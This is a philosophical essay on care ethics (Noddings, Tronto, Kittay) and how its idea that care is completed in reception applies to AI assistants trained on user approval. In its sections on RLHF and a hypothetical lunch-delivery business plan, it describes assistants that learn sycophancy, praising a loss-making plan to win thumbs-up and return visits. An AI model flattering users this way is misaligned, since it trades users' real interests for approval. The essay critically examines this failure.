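# The completion of care in its reception, and what it requires of AI assistants

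## Care ethics, AI assistants and the question of reception

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. Infants, the very ill and the very old cannot manage without someone's attention, and most people give such attention at some times and need it at others. Care ethicists think older moral theories overlooked these relations, and they put them at the centre of their own. Some also hold that care is unfinished until the person it is meant for receives it, so someone can try hard to care, and even do it well, and still not have cared in the full sense.

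The claim that care is completed in its reception now applies to AI assistants, which its proponents did not have in mind. Companies train these assistants partly on users' reactions, such as their ratings, their thanks and whether they come back. These reactions may not show that the help succeeded.

### Where care ethics came from

The psychologist Carol Gilligan did most to start care ethics. As a graduate student at Harvard she worked with Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people mature morally by moving towards more universal principles, and whose studies scored girls well below boys. Gilligan came to suspect that the scale was at fault. Her best-known evidence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* recounts, is two children's answers to a dilemma. A man named Heinz cannot afford the overpriced drug that would save his sick wife, and the children must decide whether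 he should steal it. Jake treats the question almost as a sum, reasoning that life outweighs property and so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worries that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she expects the druggist to help once someone explains the situation to him. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) Gilligan argued that answers like Amy's show a different and equally legitimate way of reasoning that attends to relationships and what will become of them.

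Critics objected that Gilligan drew on narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges. She herself heard the "care" voice in men as well as women. The link with gender is still disputed, but the philosophical theory doesn't depend on it.

Three later writers matter most for the question of reception. Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, based her ethics in *Caring* (1984) on the encounter between two people. Joan Tronto, a political theorist, asked in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) who does the work of care and who can pay to avoid it. Eva Kittay came to the subject through disability and often writes about her disabled daughter, Sesha.

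Care ethics differs from theories built on principles, of which Immanuel Kant's is the standard example. Collins, in *Care Ethics*, describes a principle as an if-then statement whose second half is an instruction, such as "if you have made a promise, keep it". Care ethicists object that such statements are too general, because the reasons for keeping this promise to this person come from details that no "if" clause can fully specify. Noddings, in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, applies this objection to Kant's absolute ban on lying. She opposes most lying but thinks a lie is sometimes more caring than the truth, depending on how it affects the particular person and others around them.

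Noddings also rejects utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by the total good they produce, though her talk of effects may sound like it. The utilitarian Peter Singer has argued that people in rich societies do wrong if they give less than 1% of their income to relieve the worst poverty. Noddings responds with the example of a family whose dog needs an expensive operation. She concedes that the money might save a child's life in Africa, but the family took on responsibility for the dog when they brought it home, and she refuses to condemn them for honouring it. On her view, what people owe depends heavily on their existing relationships, and a formula that ignores these leaves out something morally relevant.

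The hostility to principles can go too far. Collins points out that a nurse may feel equal sympathy for two patients, and then she needs some general rule for dividing her time. Collins also notes that care ethicists don't usually offer their theory as the whole of morality. This is useful here because an AI assistant also has duties, such as honesty, that may not come from care at all.

### Carer and cared-for

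Noddings describes care as a relation between a *carer*, whom she earlier called the "one-caring", and a *cared-for*. Tronto calls much the same pair the "care-giver" and "care-receiver". The roles belong to a particular encounter, so friends swap them all the time, though a parent and an infant mostly can't.

In Noddings's account, the carer's part begins with attention. She puts her own projects aside for the moment and tries to find out what the other is going through. She then feels moved to respond to the other's need, a shift Noddings calls motivational displacement. She may still decline to do what the other wants, because she disapproves of it or lacks the means, but she looks for a way to decline that keeps the relation intact.

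The cared-for also has a part in care, which is to respond to it, though the response need not be gratitude. Noddings counts an infant's smiles and wriggles, a patient's sigh of relief, and a student's eager pursuit of work his teacher encouraged, even if he never tells her about it. *Reception* here covers everything the cared-for may do with the care offered, whether noticing, using, accepting or refusing it.

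Carers also have to decide which needs to address. *Expressed* needs are those the cared-for voices or shows, while *assumed* needs are those the carer attributes to them. A school curriculum consists largely of assumed needs, and Noddings doesn't object to teaching children to read before they ask, but she worries about carers who stop listening. Kittay gave a small example in conversation with Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*. Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get her through exercises a therapist had prescribed, but Sesha paid no attention. When Peggy followed Sesha's eyes, she saw that Sesha was watching a leaf fall. The exercises addressed an assumed need, quite possibly a real one, but at that moment Sesha was interested in the leaf and had no words to say so.

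With this vocabulary it becomes possible to separate three things that the word "care" runs together.

One is *trying to care*. For Collins, an action is caring if the person means to serve what they take to be the other's interests. She imagines two people who each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet. One arrives in time, but the other gets stuck in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. By her definition, both cared and both deserve the same praise, although the drive that saved the dog was better care.

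The political theorist Diemut Bubeck defines care by its result. One person cares for another by meeting a need that the other could not have met alone, whatever the carer's attitude. On this definition, a nurse who despises a patient but dresses his wound properly has cared for him. Noddings finds this alien to care ethics, which she takes to be about attitudes and relations as well as practical help.

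The last is *being received as caring*. Noddings, in *Caring in education*, points to studies of schools where teachers work hard and profess to care while their students complain, "Nobody cares!" In her account, these teachers have the virtue of caring, in the sense that they conscientiously pursue what they think is good for their students, but they have not established a caring relation. A researcher who watches only the teacher will miss that.

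Good intentions, met needs and the feeling of being cared for can occur in almost any combination. A charming salesman with no good intentions can make a customer feel well looked after while meeting none of their needs and leaving them poorer.

Care ethicists disagree about how much reception matters. Noddings holds that there is no caring relation unless the cared-for recognizes the care. Tronto treats the response to care as its last phase, when people find out whether the need was met. Kittay requires the cared-for to endorse what the carer did by taking it up *as* care, explicitly or implicitly. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, argues against making recognition a necessary condition, and Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, disputes Kittay's version in particular. Any application of the idea to AI should therefore treat it as contested.

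### How people's reactions train an AI assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions on their behalf, in line with their expectations. The assistant's core is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word.

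A language model trained only to predict text needs further training to become an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model without the further training answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009, because text on the internet continues that way. A model with further training gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

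Part of that further training uses human feedback. In outline it has three steps:

1. Engineers train the model on carefully prepared questions and answers, until it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
2. People compare answers. Given two replies to the same request, a person picks the better one. A second model, the *preference model* (engineers usually say "reward model"), learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and gives any new answer a score.
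3. The assistant writes batches of answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers also limit how far the assistant can drift from where it started.

In the third step, the preference model scores answers in place of human readers. Its scores reflect whatever people tended to like in step two, including things they liked for bad reasons. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases in this kind of data. People may favour an answer that flatters or agrees with them even when it is less accurate, though no one told them to reward flattery.

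Much of this training's effect is on manner. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and tells them to rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, but training on human preferences produces the warmth people have come to expect. To a care ethicist, this difference matters because manner is part of how a person tells whether someone cares. A system that has learned only the manner could therefore mislead people about whether it cares.

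Training on human preferences is now one of several stages. Other stages reward answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics, and AI models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. According to Lambert, leading companies still see human preference data as an advantage over their competitors.

Most of the people who make these comparisons professionally are annotators working to written guidelines. An annotator judges help meant for somebody else, as a school inspector judges a lesson, so she is not the cared-for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern from the commercial side in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, where they argue that annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users want. They propose learning from the users themselves, which brings training much closer to reception in the care ethicist's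 sense.

Companies have plenty of user behaviour to choose from. Han and colleagues and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) between them mention these *approval signals*:

- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer
- a choice between two answers shown side by side
- an emoji reaction, such as a heart
- the tone of the user's next message, which would include thanks or irritation
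- whether the user carries on with the conversation
- whether the user comes back the next day, and wider patterns of use

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging an answer, however hastily. Coming back the next day doesn't express a judgment of anything in particular, so a company has to infer the approval. Deliberate signals are also scarce. In Meta's data, users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand.

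Companies can test a new version of the assistant on a small group of users to see whether these signals improve, or they can use the signals as a reward in training. OpenAI has done both with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The response of Noddings's student, who gets on with his work, is hard to find on that list. A user who closes the window and acts on good advice may leave no signal, and in the usage figures she could look like someone who lost interest.

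### The business plan

Suppose a woman has written a plan for a business that delivers lunches to offices. She has $40,000 in savings and intends to quit her job on Friday. She would charge $9 per lunch, but separate tables further down the plan list costs of $7 for food and packaging and $4 for the courier. Each lunch would therefore lose $2. She expects growth to make the business profitable, but it would increase the loss. At 200 lunches a day, her savings would last 100 working days. She pastes the plan into an AI assistant and asks, "What do you think?"

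One version of the assistant praises her idea as fresh and her research as thorough, then suggests some names for the company. She types, "Thank you, this is exactly what I needed," and comes back the next day for help with a logo.

In another version, the assistant adds up the costs, shows that each sale loses money, and asks whether she could charge more or do without the courier. She clicks the thumbs-down and closes the window.

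The version that praised the plan scores better on nearly every signal listed above. If the company trains on these reactions, the training will favour the praise over the arithmetic.

It is less clear what a care ethicist should conclude. Noddings's account needs a carer who really cares, and whether a program can even try to care for anyone is a hard question. Readers who doubt that it can may imagine two friends instead of the two versions, and most of the puzzle remains. The critical answer met the woman's need to know before Friday that the numbers don't work, but that was an assumed need. Her question was open, and she may have been asking for courage. She may also have disliked the answer's wording more than its content, in which case a gentler critic might have kept her in the conversation. Noddings allows that a lie can be caring, but she judges lies by their effect on the cared-for,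 and this one could cost the woman her savings.

The answer may also depend on when the recipient is asked. Parents who overrule a child often tell themselves that the child will thank them later. Kittay accepts this test and the possibility of failing it. "If they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care," she told Potma. The woman might reread the critical answer in a month and be grateful for it, or she might never open it again.

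Which version completed an act of care: the one she thanked, the one she marked down, or neither?

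## Noddings: recognition by the cared-for completes care

On Nel Noddings's account, the answer is probably neither. The woman gave thanks for the praise, but it didn't take her savings into account, and whatever care there was in the arithmetic didn't reach her. For Noddings, care requires both someone who cares and someone who receives the care. She bases this on a close description of what happens between two people when one cares for the other.

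### From attention to action

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) argues that caring begins with a kind of attention she calls *engrossment*. It need not be intense, and it may lie dormant for long periods, but while it lasts the carer takes in the other person's experience before she starts to analyse it. Noddings contrasts this with the common idea of empathy, in which I put myself in your place and ask how I would feel there. She imagines a lunch with colleagues, one of whom she has never much respected. He describes what he went through in the wartime navy and how it led him to become a teacher. Although she knows she would have acted differently in his place, for a moment she feels what he says he felt. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, but she is now prepared to care for him.

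A well-meaning carer can easily fail to attend to the other person. Noddings pictures herself as a teacher who loves mathematics and meets a student who hates it. Her impulse is to make him love it too, and she could cite research linking enjoyment with achievement. She counts this as a failure of attention, because she has not asked how it would feel to hate mathematics. To the student, the subject is "bleak, jumbled, scary, boring". A carer starts from his view of it and helps him find his own reason to learn it, or lets him reject it honestly.

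In 1984 Noddings declined to treat how a carer knows she has understood as a question of knowledge. She compared it to a toothache, where a person can't be mistaken about being in pain, though the cause may not be a tooth. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) is more worried about error. She writes that people say "I know how you feel" too quickly, and that the remedy is to ask questions and think about the answers. She also rewrites the golden rule so that we do unto others as *they* would have done unto them.

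Attention leads to motivational displacement, the carer's sense that she must do something. Her energy begins to flow towards the other person, "perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends", so she can work for his good without wanting everything he wants.

The carer then acts, usually by making plans. Noddings somewhat distrusts plans, because a person in difficulty can become a "problem" to solve, and the solver may stop looking at the person. So she wants the carer to keep turning back to the person. In one of her cases, a Ms. Brown has promised to go to a concert with her husband when their child falls ill. She weighs the fever against the tickets, then looks again at her husband and child, sees that he is only annoyed while the child is really anxious, and stays home. Half an hour later the child is sound asleep. Noddings denies that this proves the decision wrong, because she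 judges it by whether Ms. Brown was responding to the needs she perceived. For the same reason, Noddings is suspicious of people who care by fixed rule. The people they care for differ, so she expects the care to vary, and when it doesn't, she suspects that they mostly want credit for caring.

### The two conditions

On page 69 of *Caring*, Noddings sets out her definition with letters, W for the carer and X for the cared-for. W and X are in a caring relation if and only if:

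1. W cares for X, in the sense just described, and
2. X recognizes that W cares for X.

Recognizing the care means receiving it honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. Noddings deliberately stops at two conditions. She does not require W to know that X has recognized the care, or X to know that W knows, and so on. If both conditions still hold when W and X change places, they care for each other.

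Noddings is defining a *relation*. The word "cares" already appears in condition 1, so W can in a sense care without X noticing, and Noddings lets W go on saying "I care for X". She calls this an ellipsis, a way of speaking that leaves out X's part. To readers who find it absurd that my caring should depend on you, she offers the parallel of teaching. Some philosophers hold that nobody has taught unless somebody has learned, and even those who disagree can see what they mean.

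Two conditions give four combinations, and *Caring* has a human case for each.

A child of about junior high age comes home late for dinner, and his mother, who has been anxious, meets him at the door. He sees her worry at once, apologises, and pours out the story of the wonderful time he has had. Her other child, in the same situation, apologises and describes the traffic in detail, but doesn't respond to the look on her face. She is a little ashamed to feel more drawn to the first. Noddings thinks the first child has given his mother something, because he has answered her worry and made it easier for her to care for him by telling her what delights him.

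In the next case, care goes unrecognized. A man and a woman love each other, but each is committed to an honourable marriage. When she falls ill, he longs to go to her but stays away because his appearance would bring her trouble, and he may resolve never to contact her again. Noddings has no doubt that he cares, but she says something is missing because his caring "is not completed in the cared-for".

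The reverse combination, recognition without care, is impossible on a strict reading, because people can only recognize what is there, so condition 2 can't hold where condition 1 fails. It becomes possible if X only has to *believe* that W cares. Noddings's closest example is a mother who loved her son well when he was small but has since become absorbed in her own worries. She sends him double messages and presses him to do what she wishes she had done herself. Because his early years taught him to expect love, he interprets everything she does in the best light. Noddings calls this ethical heroism but says that he is still not cared for. He feels the lack and manages his doubts, so a son with no doubts would be a purer example. People also pretend to recognize care, from kindness or self-interest, which makes such cases hard to detect from outside.

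Both conditions fail in a story about a school. A girl had studied far beyond her grade during two serious illnesses and was bored when she returned. Her parents asked the school to let her skip a grade. The counsellors and administrators were cordial but told them that professional parents always want to push their children. The harder the couple tried to explain, the faster the smiling replies of "We understand" came. In the end they suggested leaving the decision to the school psychologist, who found an IQ above 160 and recommended the move. The family got what it had asked for, but the parents never again felt comfortable with school officials. The school arguably cared for the girl on Bubeck's definition, which judges care by its results, but it failed the parents completely on Noddings's.

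### What counts as a response

Recognition happens in the cared-for, so the carer sees only signs of it. Noddings writes that a nod, a further question or renewed energy for a project is enough, and that thanks are not necessary. In *Caring* she puts most weight on the freedom of the cared-for to be himself. A student who thinks aloud and uses what his teacher has given him for his own purposes contributes more than one who neatly repeats it back to her.

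Infants are a problem for this view because they can hardly form the thought that their mothers care for them. Noddings draws on the philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished between meeting another person as a "Thou" and treating him as an "It". Following Buber, she holds that the cared-for only has to respond to the care and need not acknowledge it as a fact he could state.

This solves the problem of the infant but changes the definition. Condition 2 requires only recognition. The summary at the end of the same chapter adds a spontaneous response, and by 2005, in *Caring in education*, Noddings wanted the cared-for to respond "in some detectable manner". Suppose a student knows that his teacher cares about him and is glad of it, but never lets it show. They have a caring relation under the definition on page 69, but not under the later wording. The later wording suits a carer who needs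 to know how she is doing, but the earlier one seems closer to what the student would say if asked twenty years later. Outward signs are also hard to interpret. Bennett complains that almost any behaviour might qualify, and that a carer can't tell whether a student's new energy owes anything to her.

Noddings wants the response to be visible for two reasons. In a 2002 passage that Bennett quotes, she writes that the carer "monitors her efforts" through responses and that they provide "the intrinsic reward of caring".

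Monitoring is easiest to see with a baby. A mother hears crying and asks, "Do you have a pain?" She doesn't expect an answer in words, but asking makes her go quiet and watch for a knee drawn up or a fist in the mouth. What she does next depends on what she sees. Older people can say more, but their carers depend on their responses in much the same way. Noddings thinks teachers forget how much they depend on their students for this, as physicians depend on patients.

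The cared-for's response rewards the carer and keeps her going. Noddings describes a mother with two bright, pleasant babies. One answers her smiles and funny faces while the other looks across the room, and the mother confesses that she enjoys the responsive baby more. A carer who goes a long time without a response can end up thinking mainly about her own burdens. Noddings traces some teacher burnout to this lack of response. When a school requires teachers to produce specified behaviour in their students, the students have less room to respond freely, and their free response is a large part of what makes teaching worthwhile.

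The same response need not both encourage a carer and inform her. A patient's polite smile may keep a nurse going through a long shift without showing her whether the new pillow helped. If a baby screams louder when his father picks him up, the father learns a good deal but isn't rewarded. The scream doesn't complete his care either, since Noddings specified in 2005 that the response must be affirmative. So a carer may learn most from responses that leave her care incomplete.

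The carer also isn't supposed to pursue the cared-for's response as a reward. Noddings says that demanding it is futile and inconsistent with caring for him. Parents can't always act in ways that bring immediate pleasure, and a parent who does may be seeking credit. This raises a concern for any company that trains an assistant on approval signals.

### When no response comes

Noddings wrote in 1992, in another passage that Bennett quotes, that mothers and other carers of infants who cannot respond normally are "worn down by the lack of completion". This is good evidence that the response matters to carers, but weaker evidence that a mother who gets no response has no caring relation with her child. That difference is part of Bennett's case against making recognition a necessary condition.

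*Caring* also considers an adult who can't perceive the care that someone gives him, perhaps because he is paranoid. The carer has met condition 1 and is tempted to insist that she cares and that the fault is his. Noddings allows that she may be right about the fault, but an observer would still have to report that he does not feel cared for, so the caring has been "only partly actualized". This need not lead to blame, and *Two Concepts of Caring* (Noddings, 1999) suggests the phrase "no-fault failure" for schools where hard-working teachers hear that nobody cares.

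The word "partly" softens the definition. An "if and only if" condition separates caring relations from everything else, while something partly actual can be more or less so. One way to reconcile them, which Noddings doesn't spell out, is to apply the condition to the relation and "partly" to the carer's half, which can be fully present when the other half is missing.

In *Caring*, completion also limits what people owe one another, which many readers will find harder to accept. Noddings holds that nobody is obliged to summon the feeling of "I must" when there is no possibility that the other person will complete the care. She concludes that she has no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because their response could not reach her unless she abandoned the people she is already obliged to care for. When a response is possible, the obligation is absolute, and the other person's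 potential for a growing response helps decide who comes first.

An existing relation also creates an obligation, so the mother of the unresponsive baby must still care for it. But a stranger who can't respond has only a weak claim to care, even though he may well be the person in greatest need. By 1999 Noddings had partly revised this position. She thought she had given too little attention to "caring about" distant people, which may be the foundation of justice. She still ranked it below direct care, because she valued it for creating the conditions in which direct care can flourish.

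### Virtue carers and relational carers

Her 1999 essay replied to Michael Slote, a philosopher who wanted to treat caring as a virtue of the carer. Slote thought it odd to give people moral credit for accepting care when the carer makes the effort. Noddings answered that the recipient's contribution may be "the very heart of care theory". A responsive baby isn't virtuous, but he contributes something real to the relation, which she thinks traditional moral theories cannot describe. She keeps the everyday use of "caring" as praise for a person's character, but doesn't think it is the best place to start.

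Noddings uses the distinction to describe two kinds of teacher. *Virtue carers* decide what their students need, often before meeting them, and work faithfully to meet these assumed needs. Noddings says that students often remember them for the line "Some day you'll thank me for this!" Kittay treats that prediction as a test the carer may fail. Noddings considers it typical of people whose efforts to care often go wrong, and she adds that the students who most need a caring relation suffer most. *Relational carers* listen first and work, at least to some degree, with the needs students express. Noddings concedes that few teachers are purely one or the other.

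Noddings's cautionary examples are extreme. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Thomas Gradgrind loves his daughter Louisa and forbids her to wonder about anything or to read fairy tales, and she grows up out of touch with her own feelings. The father of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein was inflexible and dictatorial, and three of Wittgenstein's brothers killed themselves, though Noddings doesn't hold the father solely responsible. She thinks both fathers cared in the virtue sense. One novel and one family can illustrate her point, but they can't show how often devoted parents and teachers go wrong in this way.

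The same essay has a more ordinary case that tests the definition better. Students say of a strict teacher, with some admiration, "She makes us work hard." They do what she tells them but have no real interest in the subject. They guiltily describe her as caring, yet they do not feel cared for. Condition 2 seems to hold, because they believe that she cares, but Noddings would not call this a caring relation, so condition 1 must have failed. The students recognize the teacher's good intentions, and she is devoted to their success, but condition 1 requires receptive attention to the students themselves, which she has not given.

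A relational carer can't simply drop the assumed needs. The teacher of the student who hates mathematics still has the job of teaching it to him. Noddings would have her put the school's demands aside for a while, talk with him about other things, and build trust. She may then win his cooperation, or they may agree that he could reasonably take another path in life. But many of the other students are ready for the lesson, and the school will judge the teacher by test scores. Noddings admits that under this pressure a relational carer may give up and settle for virtue caring. She suggests keeping teachers and students together for about three years instead of one, so that trust has time to grow.

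### Refusing a request

Listening to an expressed need doesn't commit the carer to meeting it. A child begs for a strawberry sundae just before dinner. Noddings thinks his mother can rightly refuse, but she should see the sundae through his eyes as well as her own. Some evenings the rule against dessert before dinner will seem a bit stuffy, and she will say yes. A child who has seen this is more likely to believe, when she says no, that her reasons are worth his attention.

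In a harder case, a graduate student brings his professor a research proposal that involves deceiving the subjects. She can feel his pride in the proposal and his fear of having wasted months. The subjects are at a disadvantage because they haven't been chosen yet, so she can't feel anything on their behalf. Noddings suggests that she imagine someone she loves among them, and ask how that person would react to the deception and how she herself would feel about it. If she has thought about it with an open mind and still believes the research is wrong, she can't take part, but she still owes the student a reply that keeps "the door of communication open" (Noddings, 2012).

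Someone can refuse a request and still care, because the cared-for recognizes an attitude, which can be present whatever the answer. The student may leave without his professor's approval and still know that the professor cared about him. The parents at the school knew that the counsellors didn't care, even though the parents got what they wanted. A reply to the lunch-delivery plan could have withheld approval and still given the woman a reason to keep talking.

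None of this guarantees that people will recognize the care behind a refusal, and often they can't when they have just heard "no". If they never recognize it, the care stays incomplete by Noddings's definition, even if the refusal was right.

### Is a smile enough for reciprocity?

Noddings calls the cared-for's response a form of reciprocity. In the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* in 1990, Claudia Card, in *Caring and Evil*, and Sarah Hoagland, in *Some Concerns about Nel Noddings' "Caring"*, objected that this response was too minimal to count as reciprocity. Hoagland (1990) mainly argued that Noddings's analysis runs in one direction, from the carer outwards, and that this reinforces oppressive institutions.

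The worry applies to a marriage in which the wife cooks, listens and soothes for thirty years while her husband smiles at her and gets on happily with his career. She cares for him, and he recognizes it. His contented progress is even the kind of response Noddings prizes. The marriage therefore fully meets Noddings's definition of a caring relation.

Part of Noddings's answer is that a matching return is often impossible and sometimes harmful. A baby can't look after his mother. A pupil who tried to attend to his teacher as she attends to him would learn less, and Noddings supports this with a scene from John Holt's book *How Children Fail*. A teacher holds up two rods, a black one of length 7 and a blue one of length 9, and asks what fraction the blue is of the black. A girl, Barbara, says "seven-ninths". The teacher hesitates. Barbara goes red, stares at the teacher instead of the rods,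 and says "nine-sevenths", which is correct, though Holt saw no sign that she knew why. She had learned to read the teacher without learning anything about fractions. So the cared-for gives something different in kind from what he receives, but Noddings insists that it is a real contribution, and that carers find out how much it was worth when it stops.

Noddings expects more between adults, and thinks friends and spouses should regularly exchange the roles of carer and cared-for. Replying to her critics in the same issue of *Hypatia*, she denied that caring is an individual virtue that makes continuous demands on one party. She argued that her ethic is liberating because men as well as women are expected to act as carers.

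What Noddings says about babies and pupils is convincing, but it doesn't help the wife, whose case depends on the expectation that her husband will take his turn. The two conditions don't include that expectation, so they can hold for thirty years while he never does. Noddings can consistently say that such a marriage contains a caring relation and is also unfair, but to call it unfair she has to consider who cares for the wife, not only whether the husband received her care.

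## Tronto: the response to care shows whether the need was met

In *Caring Democracy*, Joan Tronto (2013) borrows a distinction from the sociologist Kari Waerness. *Necessary care* goes to someone who could not manage without it, such as a doctor's patient. *Personal service* is work that the recipient could do himself but leaves to someone else. Waerness's example is a husband who expects his wife to clean the house. Tronto counts both as care but asks who is in command. A doctor has more power than the patient she treats, while the wife has less power than the husband she cleans for.

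Her broad definition of care, developed with Berenice Fisher, includes everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" the world they live in, so tuning a piano counts as care. Play, art and the marketing of a new product generally don't. Tronto also objects to taking a mother alone with her child as the model of care, because few societies have ever raised children that way. She cites a survey of 186 non-industrial societies that found only five in which mothers had sole charge of their children.

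### The phases of care

In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto divides care into four phases and attaches a moral quality to each. One of her examples is the effort to feed people with AIDS in American cities around 1990.

*Caring about* means noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it. For example, somebody has to realise that people weakened by AIDS may be unable to shop. The moral quality of this phase is attentiveness, and Tronto thinks a lack of it is a moral failing even when nobody intends harm. Her example is a boss who orders all his employees to come in half an hour early, although he knows that some of the women have children to look after.

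*Taking care of* means accepting responsibility for the need and working out what to do. For the meals, this involves finding a reliable source of food, coordinating volunteers and raising money. Tronto prefers "responsibility" to "obligation". Obligations usually come from promises and formal agreements, but a person can be responsible because she helped cause the problem, or because nobody else will deal with it.

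*Care-giving* is the hands-on work, such as bringing the meal to someone's door, and it requires competence. Tronto imagines an underfunded school that orders a man who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, and many philosophers would be reluctant to blame him, but Tronto doesn't think his effort excuses him. If good intentions were enough, the officials who assigned him could say they had "taken care of" mathematics even though the children learned none.

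In *care-receiving*, the last of Tronto's four phases, the person or thing cared for responds. For example, a tuned piano sounds good again, or a patient feels better. This phase's moral quality is responsiveness, which for Tronto means attending to the other's response in the other's own terms.

*Caring Democracy* renames the second phase "caring for" and adds a fifth, "caring with", which Tronto associates with trust, respect and solidarity. This phase requires a society to meet needs in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom for all. A city could deliver every meal on time and still fail this requirement if it left all the delivery work to badly paid women.

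Different people often carry out the phases of care. A nurse may notice something the physician in charge doesn't consider significant, and the officials who decide how to meet a need may never see the people who have it. Tronto therefore judges care largely by how well the phases fit together. Care-receiving is especially easy to leave out because it comes after everyone else has finished their work.

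### Getting the need right and the care wrong

In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto calls the fourth phase of care "the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met". Until then, care relies on somebody's judgement of what the need was. That judgement may be mistaken, and care can go wrong even when the judgement is right.

A volunteer brings a hot meal to a woman with limited movement. The woman is hungry, so the volunteer has understood the need correctly. She would prefer to feed herself, but that takes a long time and the volunteer has other clients waiting. If the volunteer feeds her, she gets her dinner but loses some of her dignity. The woman's reaction could reveal this problem, while noticing the need, organising the service and delivering the food would not. Tronto claims that people who ignore the response to care may never notice that they face a dilemma. She doesn't claim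 that the woman's preference must win, since the next client needs dinner too.

Whether the response is the *only* way to know if care worked depends on what counts as a response. Tronto's examples include healthier-looking children and a piano that sounds right, so a good blood test should count too. In this broad sense her claim is hard to deny, because anyone who wants to know whether care worked has to look at what it was supposed to change. Knowing whether care respected the woman's dignity requires a response in a narrower sense, something she says or shows, because no blood test would reveal that she hated being fed.

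Bennett finds three questions in Tronto's discussion that the response helps to answer:

- Did the care meet the need?
- How well did it meet the need?
- Is there now some other need?

The volunteer can answer the first question by looking at an empty plate, but the plate helps little with the others. She might learn from the woman's face that the meal went badly, and from talking to her that a longer visit would help. The question about new needs comes up even when everything has gone well, because needs change and meeting one often exposes another.

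The user with the lunch-delivery plan shows how these questions differ. If she understood the critical answer, it met her need to know about the loss, though her thumbs-down suggests it met that need badly. She then also needed to decide what to do before Friday, but she had already closed the window.

Responses to care are hard to interpret. Tronto points out that Americans prize independence and often resent having to rely on help, so someone may react angrily to good care. People can also be satisfied with too little. She cites the economist Amartya Sen on "small mercies", the satisfactions that keep very poor people barely above survival. If we judged their needs by their contentment, rich countries could use it to justify keeping most of the world's resources. A carer therefore has to judge what a response means, and Tronto expects them to consider the social and political situation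 as well as the two people involved.

### Responsiveness and the carer's power

Tronto attaches responsiveness to this phase because care usually involves unequal power. The person who needs care is to some extent in the power of the person who provides it. An office worker doesn't feel vulnerable to the janitor who empties the bins, though he would soon notice his dependence if the janitor stopped coming. For a small child or a frail old man, the dependence is obvious and the risks are greater.

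Care carries a risk of abuse, and also of paternalism, in which carers and experts come to treat their own account of a need as definitive. Responsiveness requires people to watch for both. If a carer has to find out how the other person responds, her opinion no longer settles whether she did well, and he has a chance to contradict her. But this protection is weakest for those who need it most, because someone who fears losing his only helper may say that everything is fine.

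*Moral Boundaries* is not entirely clear about who should be responsive. It introduces responsiveness as the cared-for person's response to care, but its warning about abuse must be meant for carers and their supervisors. *Caring Democracy* is clearer, treating responsiveness as the quality someone needs to observe and judge that response. This version also makes more sense as a moral demand, since nobody would blame a patient in a coma for failing to respond.

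Tronto distinguishes responsiveness from putting oneself in the other's position. She wants the carer to consider that position as the other person expresses it. A carer who instead imagines herself in the other's place, which Tronto mocks as a game of "musical moral chairs", can bring her own assumptions with her. A volunteer who asks herself whether she would mind being fed might honestly answer no, because she has always fed herself and would imagine a brief inconvenience, while the woman in front of her faces it every day.

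Tronto does give imagination a role earlier in the process. She says that caring about others often involves putting oneself in their position to recognise a need. A carer can imagine what someone needs, then learn from the response whether they were right.

### Who may judge the response

In 1993 Tronto didn't specify who should judge the response, though her examples implied that it need not be the recipient. One of them is a piano, which can't assess its own tuning. *Caring Democracy* states directly that the cared-for sometimes cannot respond, and that others in the setting may be able to judge how effective the care was. For example, a doctor can tell that an unconscious patient's infection has cleared. Tronto still insists that there must be some response, even when the cared-for doesn't complete the process.

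Her argument for outside judges also applies to people who can speak. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) criticises questionnaires about nursing care that only the patient may fill in, because a relative's view could be just as useful or more so. A daughter who visits every afternoon may notice that the nurses always answer her father's bell late, which he is too polite to mention.

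Outside judges bring back some of the danger that responsiveness was supposed to reduce, because the "others" in a care setting include the carers themselves, who have reasons to think well of their own work. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, an excerpt from her book *Who Cares?*, adds that in a democratic setting people will want to ask the cared-for to respond if they can. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a competent patient and a well-informed relative disagree.

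### How institutions miss the response

*Creating Caring Institutions* asks how people can tell whether a school, hospital or care agency is doing its job. A high school teacher told Tronto that she could judge a school within ten minutes of entering it. Tronto believes her, but citizens without that experience need something more explicit.

Tronto objects to the surveys of customer satisfaction that managers often rely on, because satisfying consumers may not be the same as caring for them adequately. The market's idea of a consumer is someone rational, independent and informed enough to choose, and a person in need of care may not be all of these. Competition doesn't solve the problem either, because the better of two nursing homes may still be bad. A company that counts thumbs-up clicks on an AI assistant's answers has much the same problem as a hospital that counts satisfied patients.

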